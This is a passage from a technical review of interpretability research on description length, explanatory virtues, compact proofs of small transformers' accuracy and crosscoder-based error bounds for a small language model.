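Description length also doesn't include the work of decoding a message. One could describe a trained network very briefly by naming the data set, the training program and the random seed, but the receiver would have to repeat the training to learn anything about the network. Gauderis and colleagues concede that standard measures of complexity are a poor model of people because they assume unlimited computing power. They mention epiplexity, proposed by Finzi and others in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), as a possible remedy. It is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Gauderis and colleagues leave applying such a measure to interpretability for future work.

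A measure of this kind might favour sparse graphs more clearly than description length does. In the example with two layers of 1,024 units, a reader had to follow at most a quarter as many connections on each input in the sparse graph as in the dense one. This advantage would remain even if the sparse graph took more bits to send.

### Simplicity among other virtues

Philosophers of science judge explanations by several virtues, including simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies this approach to interpretability, where the virtues also include accuracy, precision and describing causal mechanisms. Occam's razor favors the simpler explanation when the alternatives are equally good in other respects, but a sparse graph that omits weak connections is often a little less accurate than the dense graph it replaces.

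The virtues can conflict. Bushnaq and colleagues needed their ablation test to rule out a decomposition that works as a lookup table, because it would have had the shorter description under their coding scheme. Gauderis and colleagues would reply that they minimise length only among explanations that are faithful enough. This is reasonable, and one could set minimum standards for the other virtues too, but the more standards one sets, the less the choice depends on description length.

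### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether better understanding makes for shorter descriptions in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turned explanations of a network into proofs that its accuracy is at least some number. The simplest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. Someone who understands the network can rule out many cases at once. The proof must be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a wrong explanation leads to a low guarantee instead of a false one.

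Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, differing only in random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had one attention head each and were 99.92% accurate on average. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Gross and colleagues used all or part of this explanation in 102 proof strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. They measured understanding by the number of unexplained dimensions, the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions hold.

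| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also avoid checking all triples of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also approximate the attention matrix by low rank | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

Dividing the network into three paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Across all strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but in the last two rows the longer proof leaves fewer unexplained. The number of unexplained dimensions is itself a kind of length, so the correlation doesn't show that people understood the networks better.

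Gross and colleagues found clearer evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee at the same length. Some proofs exploit low rank rather than sparsity, by treating the matrix that determines attention between numbers as rank-one. The approximation is good because the matrix's strongest rank-one piece is about 620 times as strong as the next. In networks where that piece dominated even more, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher, and for one group of strategies this accounted for 41% of the variation.

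The main obstacle was noise with no apparent structure. The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices. Approximating the product by rank one causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the smaller matrices one by one, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a person could have a short and correct explanation of a network for which no short proof exists, so a long proof isn't good evidence of poor understanding. They suggest that estimates for the typical case might work better than guarantees for the worst case.

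Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare competing explanations. They trained 100 networks to predict the result of applying two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five items, one after the other. An earlier explanation relied on each neuron responding in nearly the same way to whole sets of rearrangements. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons' weights also follow small sets of vectors, and that each rearrangement only permutes the vectors within a set. If this holds exactly, symmetry makes it possible to check all 14,400 pairs by running an idealised network once and bounding how far the real one differs from it.

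Proofs based on the new explanation took an average of 0.75 seconds to check, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. They guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. In many of the failures, Wu and colleagues could identify how the network departed from their explanation. Proofs based on the earlier explanation guaranteed an accuracy of only zero for every network, although its observations about the neurons were correct. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless guarantee as only weak evidence against it.

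Their explanation also accounts for which circuits networks learn most often. Two kinds of circuit for this task use four-dimensional representations, but one needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100. Networks learn the smaller one much more often, and among the other kinds they also learn smaller circuits more often. This somewhat supports the idea that training favours compact mechanisms, at least in very small networks.

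In both studies, people had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. The error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound times a constant, plus a new error. If the constant were 2 and each layer added an error of 0.01, the bound would be about 41 after 12 layers. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

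Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The paper adds a training penalty that makes each neuron depend mainly on one feature at a time. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total input to a neuron on average. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error.

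These sparser interactions barely changed scores on an automated test of interpretability. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to judge whether the feature would be active on new examples. With a strong penalty, it recognised 88% of the active examples and 92% of the inactive ones, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty. Farnik and colleagues also found that features with sparser connections scored about as well as ordinary ones. But such tests check whether an explanation matches the inputs that activate a feature, not whether a person can follow how features affect one another, which is where sparse connections should help.

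None of these studies of compact proofs compares description length in bits with how well people understand an explanation. Experimenters could test the connection by giving people equally faithful descriptions of the same network, with different lengths, and measuring how accurately people predict the network's outputs on new inputs or after a change to its weights.
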